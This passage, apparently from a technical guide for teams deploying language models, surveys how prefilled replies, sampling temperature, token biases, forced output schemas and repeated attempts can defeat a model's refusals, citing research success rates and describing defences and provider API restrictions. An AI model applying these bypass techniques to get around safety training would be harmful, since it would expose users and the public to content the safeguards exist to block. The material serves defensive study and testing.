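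Training on long conversations could address the cause, but only providers and teams that train their own models can do it. The circuit-breaker result suggests that resistance to single messages does not automatically carry over to long conversations. The training data is also harder to make, because each new message must respond to what the model just wrote. Russinovich and colleagues propose using their automated attacker to generate such conversations. For ordinary tasks, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), a paper on how conversation history affects later replies, cites work that uses reinforcement learning to counter the losses Laban's team found.

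A team that hosts an open-weight model can also intervene while the model runs. Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping. At selected layers, the software replaces the activations h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis at that layer, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 7, nothing changes. If the position is 2, the formula moves it up to 5. On prompts that told Qwen and Llama to adopt a harmful persona, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the combined score on four tests of ability. It also improved the replies when the researchers replayed the distressing conversations. These were a handful of cases, so a team should test capping on its own long conversations before relying on it.

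Judging the whole conversation is the best remedy for escalation, because the direction is visible only across turns. Opus 4.6's replies show that a current model can recognise the pattern, but they don't measure how much a separate check would add. The processing required grows quickly as the conversation gets longer. Over 30 exchanges of 1,000 tokens, a check that rereads everything after each exchange processes 465,000 tokens, compared with 30,000 for one that reads each exchange once. An integrator can reduce this by running the full check every few turns and before any sensitive action, such as a refund. A classifier can also miss a short harmful passage in a long transcript, so the full check should supplement the check on each exchange.

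## Deciding whether callers may begin the model's reply

An escalation attack uses the messages that come before the model's reply. Some APIs also accept a prefill, which is text the caller writes as the opening words of the reply.

Prefill has legitimate uses. Suppose the kitchen shop uses the model to sort complaints and asks it for a JSON object naming the product and the fault. Sometimes the model starts with a friendly sentence, which the shop's software can't read. The shop can end its request with an assistant turn containing only an opening brace, and the model will continue with the first field. *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, Anthropic's guide to older Claude models, recommends the technique for fixing formats such as JSON and XML, skipping introductions, and keeping Claude in character during role-play.

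An attacker can use a prefill to start an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give. This resembles forging an earlier assistant turn, except that the caller writes the opening of the new reply instead of leaving it to the model.

### Why the first words matter

Let x be the request. Without a prefill, the software draws the first token of the reply from

P(y₁ | x)

If the caller supplies k tokens p₁, …, pₖ, the software skips the first k choices and draws the next token from

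P(yₖ₊₁ | x, p₁, …, pₖ)

A model continues from the supplied tokens however unlikely it was to generate them itself. Suppose a model starts 99% of its replies to a harmful request with a refusal and never helps after refusing. It starts the other 1% by agreeing, and 90% of those replies turn out harmful. The overall chance of a harmful answer is then 0.9%. If an attacker supplies the agreement, the chance rises to 90% with no change to the model.

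These numbers are invented, but Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that real models behave similarly. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they argue that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, and they call this shallow safety alignment. When they sent 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat and a small Gemma chat model from Google, Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time, and Gemma opened with a single stock phrase 97% of the time.

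The researchers then tested the base versions of these models, which have had no safety training. Llama's base model gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. When the researchers started its replies with an apology and a refusal, the rate fell to 2%. For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85% to 1%. Text that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to help, so a model that has learned only to open with a refusal can appear safe.

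Qi and colleagues also compared the probabilities that each chat model and its base model assigned to each token of the same harmful answers. The probabilities differed most in the first few tokens and much less after that. The researchers trace this to training. People who write example replies don't begin to help and then refuse halfway through. When developers reward or penalise a model's own replies, nearly all its replies to harmful requests already open with a refusal, so training hardly ever penalises what would follow a harmful opening.

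In a direct test, the researchers supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer and let the chat models continue. The attack success rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. They also noted that Claude's API accepted prefills at the time, which left it open to the same attack.

### Where in the reply a refusal can return

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) examined what happens inside a model during a prefill attack. Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open-weight model. It refused all 100 harmful requests when asked directly, but only 3 after a short prefill expressing agreement.

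The model's activations still indicated that the requests were harmful. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones at the last token of the request. A prefill cannot change the probe's reading, because the model processes text from left to right and the prefill comes after that token. A prefill also can't change the result of a filter that screens only the user's request, though rewording the request might.

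Kwon then added the model's internal signal for harm back in at different positions across the prefill and the next 18 tokens.

| Where Kwon added the signal | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| First position only | 9% |
| First half (the prefill and about 7 tokens) | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Everywhere | 41% |

A refusal could therefore return early in the reply but hardly at all later. The experiment covered only the first sentence or two, so it doesn't show what happens further into a long answer. The prefill's length also mattered. Kwon could reverse 86% of attacks with a very short prefill, but no more than 12% of those with a long one that committed the model to a detailed answer.

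A more complete intervention worked better. Kwon measured the average difference between the model's activations when it refused and when it complied, then added that difference to its activations early in new replies. Refusals of harmful requests rose to 74%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. On Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, refusals of harmful requests rose to 69%.

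In another experiment, Kwon stopped the early part of the reply from drawing on the prefill, and harmful content fell from 51% to 18% of replies. The same change reduced harmful content from 64% to 25% in the base version of the model, which has no safety training. The prefill therefore seems to work mainly through ordinary continuation, as the formula implies, and does not need to switch off a special safety mechanism.

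Kwon worked alone, mostly with models of under 4 billion parameters, and detected refusals by searching for fixed phrases. With the prefill, two larger models still refused more often than the smaller ones. Their refusal rates fell from 98% to 24% at 7 billion parameters and from 100% to 15% at 14 billion.

### A test of 50 open-weight models

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), of the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, ran the largest study of prefill attacks so far, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. They tested 23 strategies for writing prefills on 50 models from six developers. Their main test set has 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All of these requests are unambiguously harmful, so proper answers to harmless questions aren't counted as successful attacks.

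The researchers generated 115 prefills for each request, five per strategy. Two safety models judged the answers without seeing the prefills. The first, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, rated how much an answer would help someone cause harm, and the second, Qwen3Guard, labelled it harmful or not. An answer counted as a success only if the first scored it at least 0.8 out of 1 and the second labelled it harmful.

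The study reports two success rates. The best-strategy rate is the share of requests for which at least one of five prefills worked, using only the strategy that worked best on that model. The any-strategy rate is the share for which at least one of all 115 prefills worked. The second rate is always at least as high because it allows 115 attempts per request instead of five.

Among the six large recent models that the researchers highlight, the best-strategy rate was over 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next Instruct, 74% for GLM-4.7, and about 32% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The any-strategy rate approached 100% for nearly all models and was 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. An attacker needs only a few attempts if they know which strategy suits a model, and can otherwise try them all with a short program.

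To find out how much the prefills contributed, Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer at least once to 83% of the requests, so prefills could add little to its any-strategy rate. Most Llama 3 and Llama 4 models were also easy to defeat by repetition alone. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused most consistently in this baseline, so their results are better evidence that prefills cause harmful answers.

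Averaged over the six models, the best prefill strategy succeeded on 73.7% of requests, while prefills that only expressed general agreement succeeded on 19.6%. A developer who tests a model with one simple prefill could therefore conclude that it is much safer than it is.

Larger models were no safer than smaller ones. Within most model families, the any-strategy rate was about the same at every size, and it rose with size in one group of Qwen reasoning models. The researchers suggest that training matters more than the number of parameters.

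### Prefills in reasoning models

An attacker can supply the start of a reasoning model's working notes instead of the start of its final answer. When Struppek and colleagues did this, the DeepSeek, Qwen3, GLM and Kimi models typically put the harmful content in their notes and often refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successes because the notes contained well-organised instructions and anyone who runs the model can read them. On a hosted service that hides the notes, the user would see only the refusal, so these rates overstate the risk there. Integrators therefore have another reason to hide the notes from users.

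The gpt-oss models resisted this version of the attack better. The any-strategy rate for gpt-oss-120b was 25% when the prefills were in its notes, but rose to at least 99% when the researchers made it skip the notes and supplied the start of its final answer. Its resistance therefore depends on being able to reason about the request. Attempts to make newer Qwen models skip their notes mostly failed.

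Skipping the notes also made gpt-oss-120b less capable. Almost all strategies lowered its score on a set of mathematics problems, normally 96.2%, by 10 to 54 points. But many harmful requests call for facts more than reasoning. Prefills written for this particular model left its reasoning in place, succeeded on 92.2% of the harmful requests, and lowered its mathematics score by only 4.8 points. A prefill written for Qwen3-Next Thinking raised the attack success rate on that model from about 32% to 54.8%. Resistance to general-purpose prefills therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a model will resist someone who has studied it.

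The study relied on automated judges, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. The researchers read a sample and found a few errors, which did not seem to affect the overall pattern. Most of the requests were for general information, so the results are weaker evidence about difficult technical questions.

### Which APIs accept a prefill

When a request ends with an assistant message, an API can reject the request, let the model continue the message, or treat the message as finished and have the model write a new one. Rejection gives the most protection against prefill attacks. If the API treats the message as finished, the text stays in the history as a forged turn and can still influence the reply.

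Anthropic's newer models reject any request that ends in an assistant message, returning a 400 error. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, does not support prefill, and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* extends the rule to all models from Claude 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview onwards. Older models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, still accept prefills, so integrators using them lack this protection. On every model, callers can still write assistant messages earlier in the conversation.

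Anthropic gives no reason for the change in its release note for Opus 4.6. In its prompting guide, it explains that newer models are more intelligent and follow instructions better, so most tasks that once used prefill no longer need it. Anthropic's documentation does not present the change as a security measure, but the rule closes the route that Qi and colleagues described in 2024.

Other providers' APIs are less uniform, and Struppek and colleagues note that several support prefill. Google's coding tool, Antigravity, offers indirect evidence about Gemini because it can run both Claude and Gemini. In the forum post *HTTP 400 Error when creating files using the Claude model*, a user reports that creating a file failed with Claude because the request contained a prefill, but worked after a switch to Gemini. Gemini may therefore accept requests that end in an assistant message, or Antigravity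 may send it a different request.

An integrator can use a harmless test to check whether an API accepts prefilled replies. It sends a question about kettles, followed by an assistant message that stops mid-sentence. If the API accepts prefills, the reply will complete the sentence. If the API treats the message as finished, the model will start a new reply, and if it rejects prefills, it will return an error. The integrator should repeat the test for each model and platform it uses, and after every upgrade.

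Even if the model accepts prefills, the shop's customers should not be able to send them. A server that builds each request itself already prevents this. If the shop uses its own prefill, the server should take it from a fixed list and never copy customer text into it, since the model would continue that text as its own words.

### Accidental prefills

Developers sometimes send a prefill accidentally because a bug leaves an assistant message at the end of the history. Older Claude models continue that message, so the mistake can go unnoticed. Newer models return an error, which exposed the problem in several products.

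In a forum post titled *Bug*, an Antigravity user describes sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 that ran normally at first and then failed mid-task. One session used 130 credits and returned nothing useful. The user suspected that, after several turns, the tool had started sending histories that ended in an assistant message. Another post, *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, includes an error requiring the conversation to end with a user message, which fits this explanation. That error dates from June 2026, more than four months after the model's release. The user claimed that over 70% of requests failed, but nobody has confirmed the figure.

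Software for voice assistants had the same problem. A developer, jcbjoe, reported that tool calls in pipecat, an open-source framework, crashed with Claude 4.6 models. The suggested workaround, already used in another framework, LiveKit, was to add a blank message at the end of the request.

A blank message stops the error but may leave the underlying fault in place. Suppose the shop's assistant writes that it is looking up an order, and a bug then loses the database result. The software sends the history again with the assistant's message at the end. A model that accepts prefills may continue that message and invent a delivery date. If the software adds a blank message, a newer model has to reply without the result, and it may invent a date too. A better repair is for the server to check the last turn before sending each request. If that turn is the assistant's, the server should stop, log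 the request and identify the missing message.

### What can replace a prefill

Developers who relied on prefill had to change their code when they moved to Claude 4.6. ProAndMax complained in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* that Anthropic had removed the feature without a deprecation period, and published a small program that turns each prefill into an instruction to begin the reply with the same text. Existing code then runs again, but the model may not follow the instruction, whereas a prefill guarantees the opening.

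Anthropic suggests a replacement for each common use:

| Former use of prefill | Replacement | What the integrator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a JSON format | Structured outputs | The option of sending a request without a schema |
| Choosing one label from a list | Structured outputs, or a tool that accepts only those labels | On some newer models, the ability to force the tool call |
| Skipping an introduction | An instruction in the system prompt, with software to delete any introduction that remains | Certainty about the first words |
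| Continuing an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes the end of the reply, or a new attempt | A seamless join, or the cost of the first attempt |
| Repeating a reminder in a long conversation | The same reminder in a user turn | A reminder in the assistant's own voice |
| Getting past an unnecessary refusal | A clearer request | Any means of overriding the refusal |

For the shop's complaints, structured outputs are better than a prefill. The provider makes the model's reply follow the integrator's schema. Prefilling an opening brace fixes only the first character, so the model could still leave out a field or add a comment at the end. Structured outputs guarantee the whole structure, although attackers may be able to exploit a schema that outsiders can edit.

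Tools are a less reliable substitute for prefilling than they used to be. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 reject requests that force the model to call a tool, so on these models a developer can only offer the tool and check whether the model used it.

The loss in the last row of the table improves security. A developer who used a prefill to get past an unnecessary refusal was using the same technique as an attacker, and an API that accepts prefills can't distinguish between them.

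### Training models to recover from a bad opening

An API rule against prefills does not stop people who run an open-weight model themselves, since they can start the reply with any text. A team that hosts such a model can reject prefills on its own server. It should also check that callers can't turn on any option in its hosting software that makes the model continue the last message. For copies that run elsewhere, the only protection is whatever the developer trained into the model.

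Qi and colleagues proposed training a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. In terms of the earlier formula, this raises the probability of a refusal given both the request and a bad opening:

P(refusal | x, p₁, …, pₖ)

They report that this often made models considerably more robust against common attacks, including prefills.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a method that trains a model in planned stages. The researchers measured how strongly the training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 9.0 with the staged method, compared with 3.3 with a standard method. The staged models also resisted prefill attacks better. The researchers attribute this to the stronger suppression deeper into the answer, which is plausible because a prefill supplies only the first tokens and the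 attacker still needs the model to write the rest.

In November 2026, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues at the bank J.P. Morgan published *INSEP*, a defense designed mainly against abliteration. Abliteration edits a model's parameters to remove its tendency to refuse. The attacker compares the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, finds the direction in which they differ, and removes that direction from the model. INSEP trains the model so that the two sets of activations no longer differ clearly along that direction. The training also uses Qi's idea, with a new compliant opening for every harmful request at each step.

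The researchers tested eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and scored the harmfulness of their answers from 0 to 1. Under a prefill attack, the average score was 0.339 for the undefended models and 0.036 for those trained with INSEP. A rival method, LAT, scored 0.003, but partly because it ruined some models. With LAT, the smallest Llama model refused about 87% of harmless requests. INSEP's highest refusal rate on harmless requests was about 22%, on Microsoft's Phi-4, and no undefended model refused more than about 10%.

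Training on bad openings explains only part of INSEP's effect on prefills. The researchers retrained the Qwen2.5-7B model with and without that part, and also tested two other defences against abliteration, ReFAT and ART. ART always trains on harmful openings. The table shows the harm score under a prefill attack:

| Defence on Qwen2.5-7B | Without training on bad openings | With it |
|---|---|---|
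| None | 0.101 | – |
| INSEP | 0.062 | 0.022 |
| ReFAT | 0.532 | 0.199 |
| ART | – | 0.302 |

For INSEP, about half of the improvement came from training on bad openings. ReFAT made the model far more vulnerable to prefills than it was with no defence, and training on bad openings only partly fixed this. ART left the model worse off even though it includes such training. A developer who adds a defence against one attack should therefore retest the model against the others.

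INSEP's low scores may also be partly due to an easy test. The example prefill that Brugere and colleagues give is a general expression of willingness to help, similar to the openings INSEP trains on. Prefills of this kind were among the least effective in the FAR.AI study. The undefended Qwen model's score of only 0.101 also suggests a weak attack. Nobody has yet reported how INSEP performs against the stronger strategies or against prefills written for a specific model.

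A team that hosts a model can also check for signs of harm while the model is writing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that inserting the tokens that normally open an assistant turn into the middle of a reply reveals the model's assessment of whether the text is harmful. The signal became clearer as the harmful text grew longer, and it was much weaker at ordinary tokens. Kwon had little success restoring refusals after the opening of a reply, but these results suggest that the model can still detect harm at that point. A hosting team could use the signal to stop a reply, though a person running their own copy of the model would leave the check out.

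Such a person can also change the model itself. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and after six training steps its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. Brugere and colleagues did not test INSEP against harmful fine-tuning. Struppek and colleagues found that abliterated versions of three models gave harmful answers to 78–98% of requests without any prefill. Training against prefills removes the easiest way to misuse an open-weight model, but someone willing to do a little more work can still fine-tune or abliterate it.

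## Restricting sampling and output settings

A prefill changes the text that the model continues, while sampling parameters change how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. Output settings, such as a required format or a token limit, restrict what the reply can contain. Any of them can turn a refusal into an answer, whether an attacker intends this or a developer causes it by accident.

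### Temperature, top-k and top-p

For every token in its vocabulary, the model computes a score called a logit. The software converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula:

Pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature gives the most likely token more of the probability, and a high one spreads the probability more evenly. At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

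Suppose a model's reply to a harmful request can begin with one of only three tokens. One begins a refusal and has a logit of 4. The other two begin compliant answers and have logits of 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Refusal (logit 4) | Compliant (logit 1) | Compliant (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 73.6% | 16.4% | 10.0% |

The chance of a compliant opening rises from 0.3% in the first row to 26.4% in the last, although the model and the request are the same. A tester who uses greedy decoding would see no failures.

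Top-k and top-p remove unlikely tokens before the software chooses one. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With a top-p of 0.9, the refusal is certain at temperatures 0.5 and 1 because its probability alone exceeds 90%. At temperature 2, the group must also include the first compliant token to reach 90%, and the refusal's share of that group is 81.8%.

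That calculation assumes the software applies the temperature before filtering. Some hosting software filters first. In this example, that leaves only the refusal, so the model always refuses, even at temperature 2. A team that switches hosting software can therefore change the model's behaviour without changing any settings.

A lower temperature isn't always safer. If a compliant token has a logit of 1.5 and the refusal token has a logit of 1, the model refuses 44% of the time at temperature 2 but only 27% at temperature 0.5. Lowering the temperature makes the model more likely to do whatever it already tends to do, including complying with requests that its training failed to make it refuse.

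### Tests at different settings

In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) showed that changing decoding settings could defeat the safety training of the time. They varied the temperature, top-k and top-p on 11 open models, including Llama 2, and raised the share of harmful answers from as low as 0% to more than 95%. They tried dozens of settings for each request and kept the most harmful reply, so the increase reflects both the settings and the number of attempts.

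Newer open models refuse more consistently at higher temperatures. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them, from small Gemma 4 models to Qwen3.8-27B, on three sets of harmful and harmless prompts, 2,650 in total. They recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then sent those prompts ten times at higher temperatures. At temperature 2, an average of 91.9% of the replies were refusals. The lowest rate for any model on any one set was 84%, for Qwen3.8-27B, the largest model tested.

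The failures add up over repeated attempts. For 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten replies was coherent and didn't refuse. Some of those replies were harmless, since models also refuse harmless prompts by mistake. Howard and colleagues found that when a model had answered a prompt harmlessly under greedy decoding, only about 1% of its replies at temperature 2 were harmful.

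In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) examined the lower temperatures that products commonly use. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The label changed between the five runs for 5% to 12% of the requests at temperature 0 and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

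On average, the models did not comply more often at temperature 1, and full compliance was lowest there, at 3.0%, though Larsen suspects that some replies were too incoherent to count as compliance. The higher temperature mainly made each decision less predictable. Responses to requests for copyrighted text varied by far the most, while all 15 requests about self-harm got nearly the same response every time. Part of the instability comes from the labelling. A second judge also labelled the replies from two of the models, and when Larsen counted only replies on which both judges agreed, the share of requests with changing labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%.

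Larsen recommends one test per request under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, and five or more at temperatures of 0.7 and above. With that many tests, the most common label usually matches the one from the full set of runs. Matching that label is a sensible target for comparing models, but a security test also has to count rare replies, because someone who wants harmful content needs only one.

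### A defence for high temperatures

A team that hosts a model for creative writing may want a high temperature because it makes the text more varied. Howard and colleagues designed their defence for this case. The server first generates a few tokens with greedy decoding. If they match the opening of a known refusal, the server completes that refusal and returns it. Otherwise, it discards those tokens and generates the reply at the high temperature.

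The check takes little time because refusals are so uniform. In one prompt set, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 harmful requests, and 87 of the refusals opened with the same four words. Across the seven models, the defence raised the share of refusals preserved at temperature 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%. It added 2% to 4% to the typical time for an ordinary reply. A variant that first reads the model's activations at the end of the prompt added at most 0.5%.

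The defence preserves only the refusals that the model would give under greedy decoding, so it doesn't stop the model from answering requests that it already answers under that setting. It also preserves mistaken refusals of harmless requests. Integrators using a commercial API usually can't add the defence because it requires control over decoding.

### How repeated attempts add up

If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. At 0.1% per attempt, reaching the same chance takes 1,000 attempts. A short program can send that many in minutes if nobody limits its requests.

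Attempts are often not independent, so an average failure rate can be misleading. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of all test requests. If every request has the same 1% chance of success, trying each one 100 times will produce harmful answers to 63% of them. But if a tenth of the requests succeed 10% of the time and the rest never do, 100 attempts at each will produce harmful answers to only 10%. Testing each request once can't distinguish these cases, because the expected failure rate is 1% in both.

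The results from Howard and colleagues look more like the second model. At temperature 2, an average of 8.1% of replies were no longer refusals. If every prompt had that same chance, ten attempts would have produced at least one such reply for 57% of the prompts. The researchers observed 14.5% to 38.2%. The comparison is rough because the 8.1% may include incoherent replies, which the researchers excluded from the observed range.

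Greedy decoding also means that repeated attempts aren't independent, because the same request should always produce the same reply. In practice, small differences in how processors add numbers can change the reply. In Larsen's tests at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same reply all five times for 73% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 18%. Repeating a test at temperature 0 therefore gives less new information than the number of runs suggests. A provider can also cut off repeated attempts by detecting them and blocking the account.

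Researchers have tried to predict success after many attempts from a small number. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent many variations of each request and found that the attack success rate (ASR) approximately followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = a·K^(−b)

Here K is the number of attempts, and the constants a and b differ between models. If a is 2 and b is 0.3, for example, the success rate is 14% after one attempt, 61% after 100 and 88% after 10,000. The researchers could use the formula to forecast their results from a tenth of the attempts. For some models, including GPT-4o, the success rate seemed to rise slightly faster than the formula predicted.

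Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, attribute the pattern to differences between requests. They give each request its own success rate and assume that these rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that still resist after K attempts then shrinks in proportion to K^(−α), where α depends on how many requests are very hard. If an attack has succeeded on 40% of requests after 100 attempts each, then after 1,000 attempts it will have succeeded on 76% with an α of 0.4, but only 52% with an α of 0.1.

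Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of two attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the attack that was less successful on the first attempt had the higher success rate by the 15th. A provider that ranks threats by first-attempt success could therefore prioritize the attack that is less successful over repeated attempts.

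*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law, arguing that the exponent slowly increases with the number of attempts. Biroli fitted a different formula to results from five small open models, using up to 100 variations of each request, and it correctly predicted the results for 10,000 variations. If this holds more widely, forecasts with a fixed exponent will underestimate how many requests eventually succeed, which would fit the faster rise on GPT-4o. Most of the experiments used changes that only someone running the model could make, so they are weaker evidence about commercial services.

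### Settings that leave no room for a refusal

Some APIs let the caller add a number, called a token bias, to the logit of a chosen token. Suppose the shop uses a negative bias on the word "sorry" to make its assistant less apologetic. If the model opens its refusals with that word, the shop has accidentally made refusals less likely too. In the three-token example, a bias of −3 on the refusal token reduces the chance of a refusal at temperature 1 from 93.6% to 42.2%. Few products need token biases, and the shop can ask for a less apologetic tone in its system prompt instead.

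A forced output schema can have a stronger effect. To guarantee valid output, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and shares out the rest:

P′ᵢ = Pᵢ / Σⱼ Pⱼ, summed over the permitted tokens only

If the schema permits only the two compliant tokens in the example, the refusal's 93.6% probability goes to them and the model has to comply. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) makes this point about formats for program code. The schema changes the set of possible outputs without changing the prompt or the model's parameters. The same technique can also enforce safety rules, as it did in most earlier research on constrained output and safety.

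Attackers can also put text in the schema. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) describes a type of jailbreak that works through the schema instead of the user's messages. A filter that checks only the messages can miss it, so a provider needs to screen the schema as well. The shop can avoid the risk by keeping its schemas on its own server and never building them from customer text.

A careless schema can cause trouble even without an attacker. Suppose the shop's complaint form limits the model to "damaged", "late" and "wrong item", and a customer writes that her kettle gave her an electric shock. The model must pick one of the three, so her report ends up in the queue for minor damage such as cracked lids. The shop should add a value such as "needs staff" to every list, along with a field for flagging tasks the model can't complete.

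Forcing a tool call creates the same problem. If the developer requires the model to call a refund tool in every reply, the model can't ask for a missing order number and may invent one. Disabling a model's reasoning can also weaken its refusals, as FAR.AI found with gpt-oss-120b.

A token limit can remove the part of an answer that makes it safe. If a customer asks how to remove limescale from her kettle, the assistant may explain how to use an acidic cleaner but reach the limit just before warning her never to mix it with bleach. The limit can also cut off a refusal. Howard and colleagues found a small number of replies that seemed to comply at first and declined later. APIs report why a reply ended, so the shop's server can detect a truncated reply and request a shorter version instead of showing it. The server can also tell the model to put warnings before instructions.

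Short token limits are riskier with reasoning models. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* tells developers to leave room within the limit for the model's thinking. The 500-token limit that suits the shop's visible replies could run out before Opus 5.5 writes anything to the customer. The shop needs a higher limit in the API and an instruction in the system prompt to keep answers short.

### What providers now refuse

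Anthropic has gradually removed these settings from Claude's API. In 2025, Anthropic told developers moving to Sonnet 4.5 to set either the temperature or top-p, but not both. Its newer models reject more, each time with a 400 error:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Settings the API rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | Non-default temperature, top-p or top-k |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | Disabled thinking |
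| Sonnet 5 | 30 June | Non-default temperature, top-p or top-k |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | Disabled thinking at the two highest effort levels |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Forced tool calls |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Disabled thinking at any effort level, and forced tool calls |

Anthropic warns that code which sets sampling parameters can fail on Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October, even though it worked on Haiku 4.5. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Python library, released in August, no longer offers those parameters for ordinary messages.

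Developers can set an effort level to control how much the model thinks. To get valid JSON, they can use structured outputs or strict tool use, which makes any tool call the model chooses to make follow its schema. Anthropic's announcements give no reason for ending custom sampling values, forced tool calls or disabled thinking. They do mention that custom sampling on Sonnet 4.6, which still accepts it, may produce text without the watermark Anthropic uses to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic's *migration guide* warns that disabling thinking on Opus 5 can leave unwanted artifacts in the output.

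The rules stop a caller from raising the temperature to weaken refusals. The caller can still retry a refused prompt and may get a different answer, because the default setting involves chance. Testers also can't use greedy decoding, so they have to run each test several times.

According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-5.4 accepts temperature and top-p settings only when reasoning effort is "none", and returns an error if they are set at any other effort level. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users compiled a table from their own tests of OpenAI's models and concluded that reasoning models generally accept no sampling parameters. OpenAI has not endorsed the table.

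Google took a milder approach with Gemini 3 in late 2025. Its developer guide strongly recommends leaving the temperature at the default of 1.0 but does not forbid other values. Google's stated reason is that lower temperatures may cause the model to repeat itself or do worse at mathematics and reasoning.

Gateways can change these rules. OpenRouter silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k on Opus 4.7, so a request that would fail at Anthropic's API succeeds without those settings. A tester who sets the temperature to 0 through OpenRouter may think they are testing greedy decoding when they are testing the default sampling settings.

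Returning an error for an unsupported setting at least makes the problem visible, though customers may be the ones who find it. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, a representative of the coding tool Cursor admitted that Cursor was still sending a temperature to Opus 4.7 on Amazon Bedrock, which no longer accepts one. Cursor could have caught this with a single test request to the new model.

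### When the sampling software fails

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving some users replies that became nonsensical. OpenAI said in its incident report that an optimisation had introduced a bug in the step where the software chooses tokens. On certain configurations of graphics processors, this step produced slightly wrong token numbers, which resulted in words that made no sense together. OpenAI learned of the problem from users and had fixed it by the next day. It did not publish the number of people affected.

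Anthropic had two less obvious failures in August 2025, which it described in a postmortem that September. In one, a performance optimisation on some servers began to give high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, starting on 25 August. Some users who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters, and some of the code Claude wrote had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

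Anthropic also changed its token-selection code that month, which exposed a hidden bug in the compiler for Google's TPU chips. Parts of the calculation used different levels of numerical precision and could identify different tokens as the most probable, so the most probable token sometimes dropped out of the selection. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it had affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company returned to the earlier code and later replaced the fast, approximate method of finding the top tokens with an exact one.

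Anthropic's own evaluations missed both problems, partly because Claude often recovers from a single wrong token. Users reported symptoms, but these differed between platforms. A separate routing fault, which sent 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers in its worst hour, made the causes harder to tell apart. Anthropic then added tests for unexpected characters and began running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

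Neither company reported that these faults had weakened refusals, but the second Anthropic bug shows how they could. In the three-token example, a fault that drops the most probable token removes the refusal. A team that monitors only for gibberish would miss this, because the resulting answer can be fluent.

### Setting and retesting the values

For the kitchen shop, or any integrator with a similar product, the work takes five steps:

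1. Store every setting on the server, separately for each model, and leave out any parameter that the model rejects. If the provider returns an error, the server should log it and alert someone. It should not try other settings until one works.
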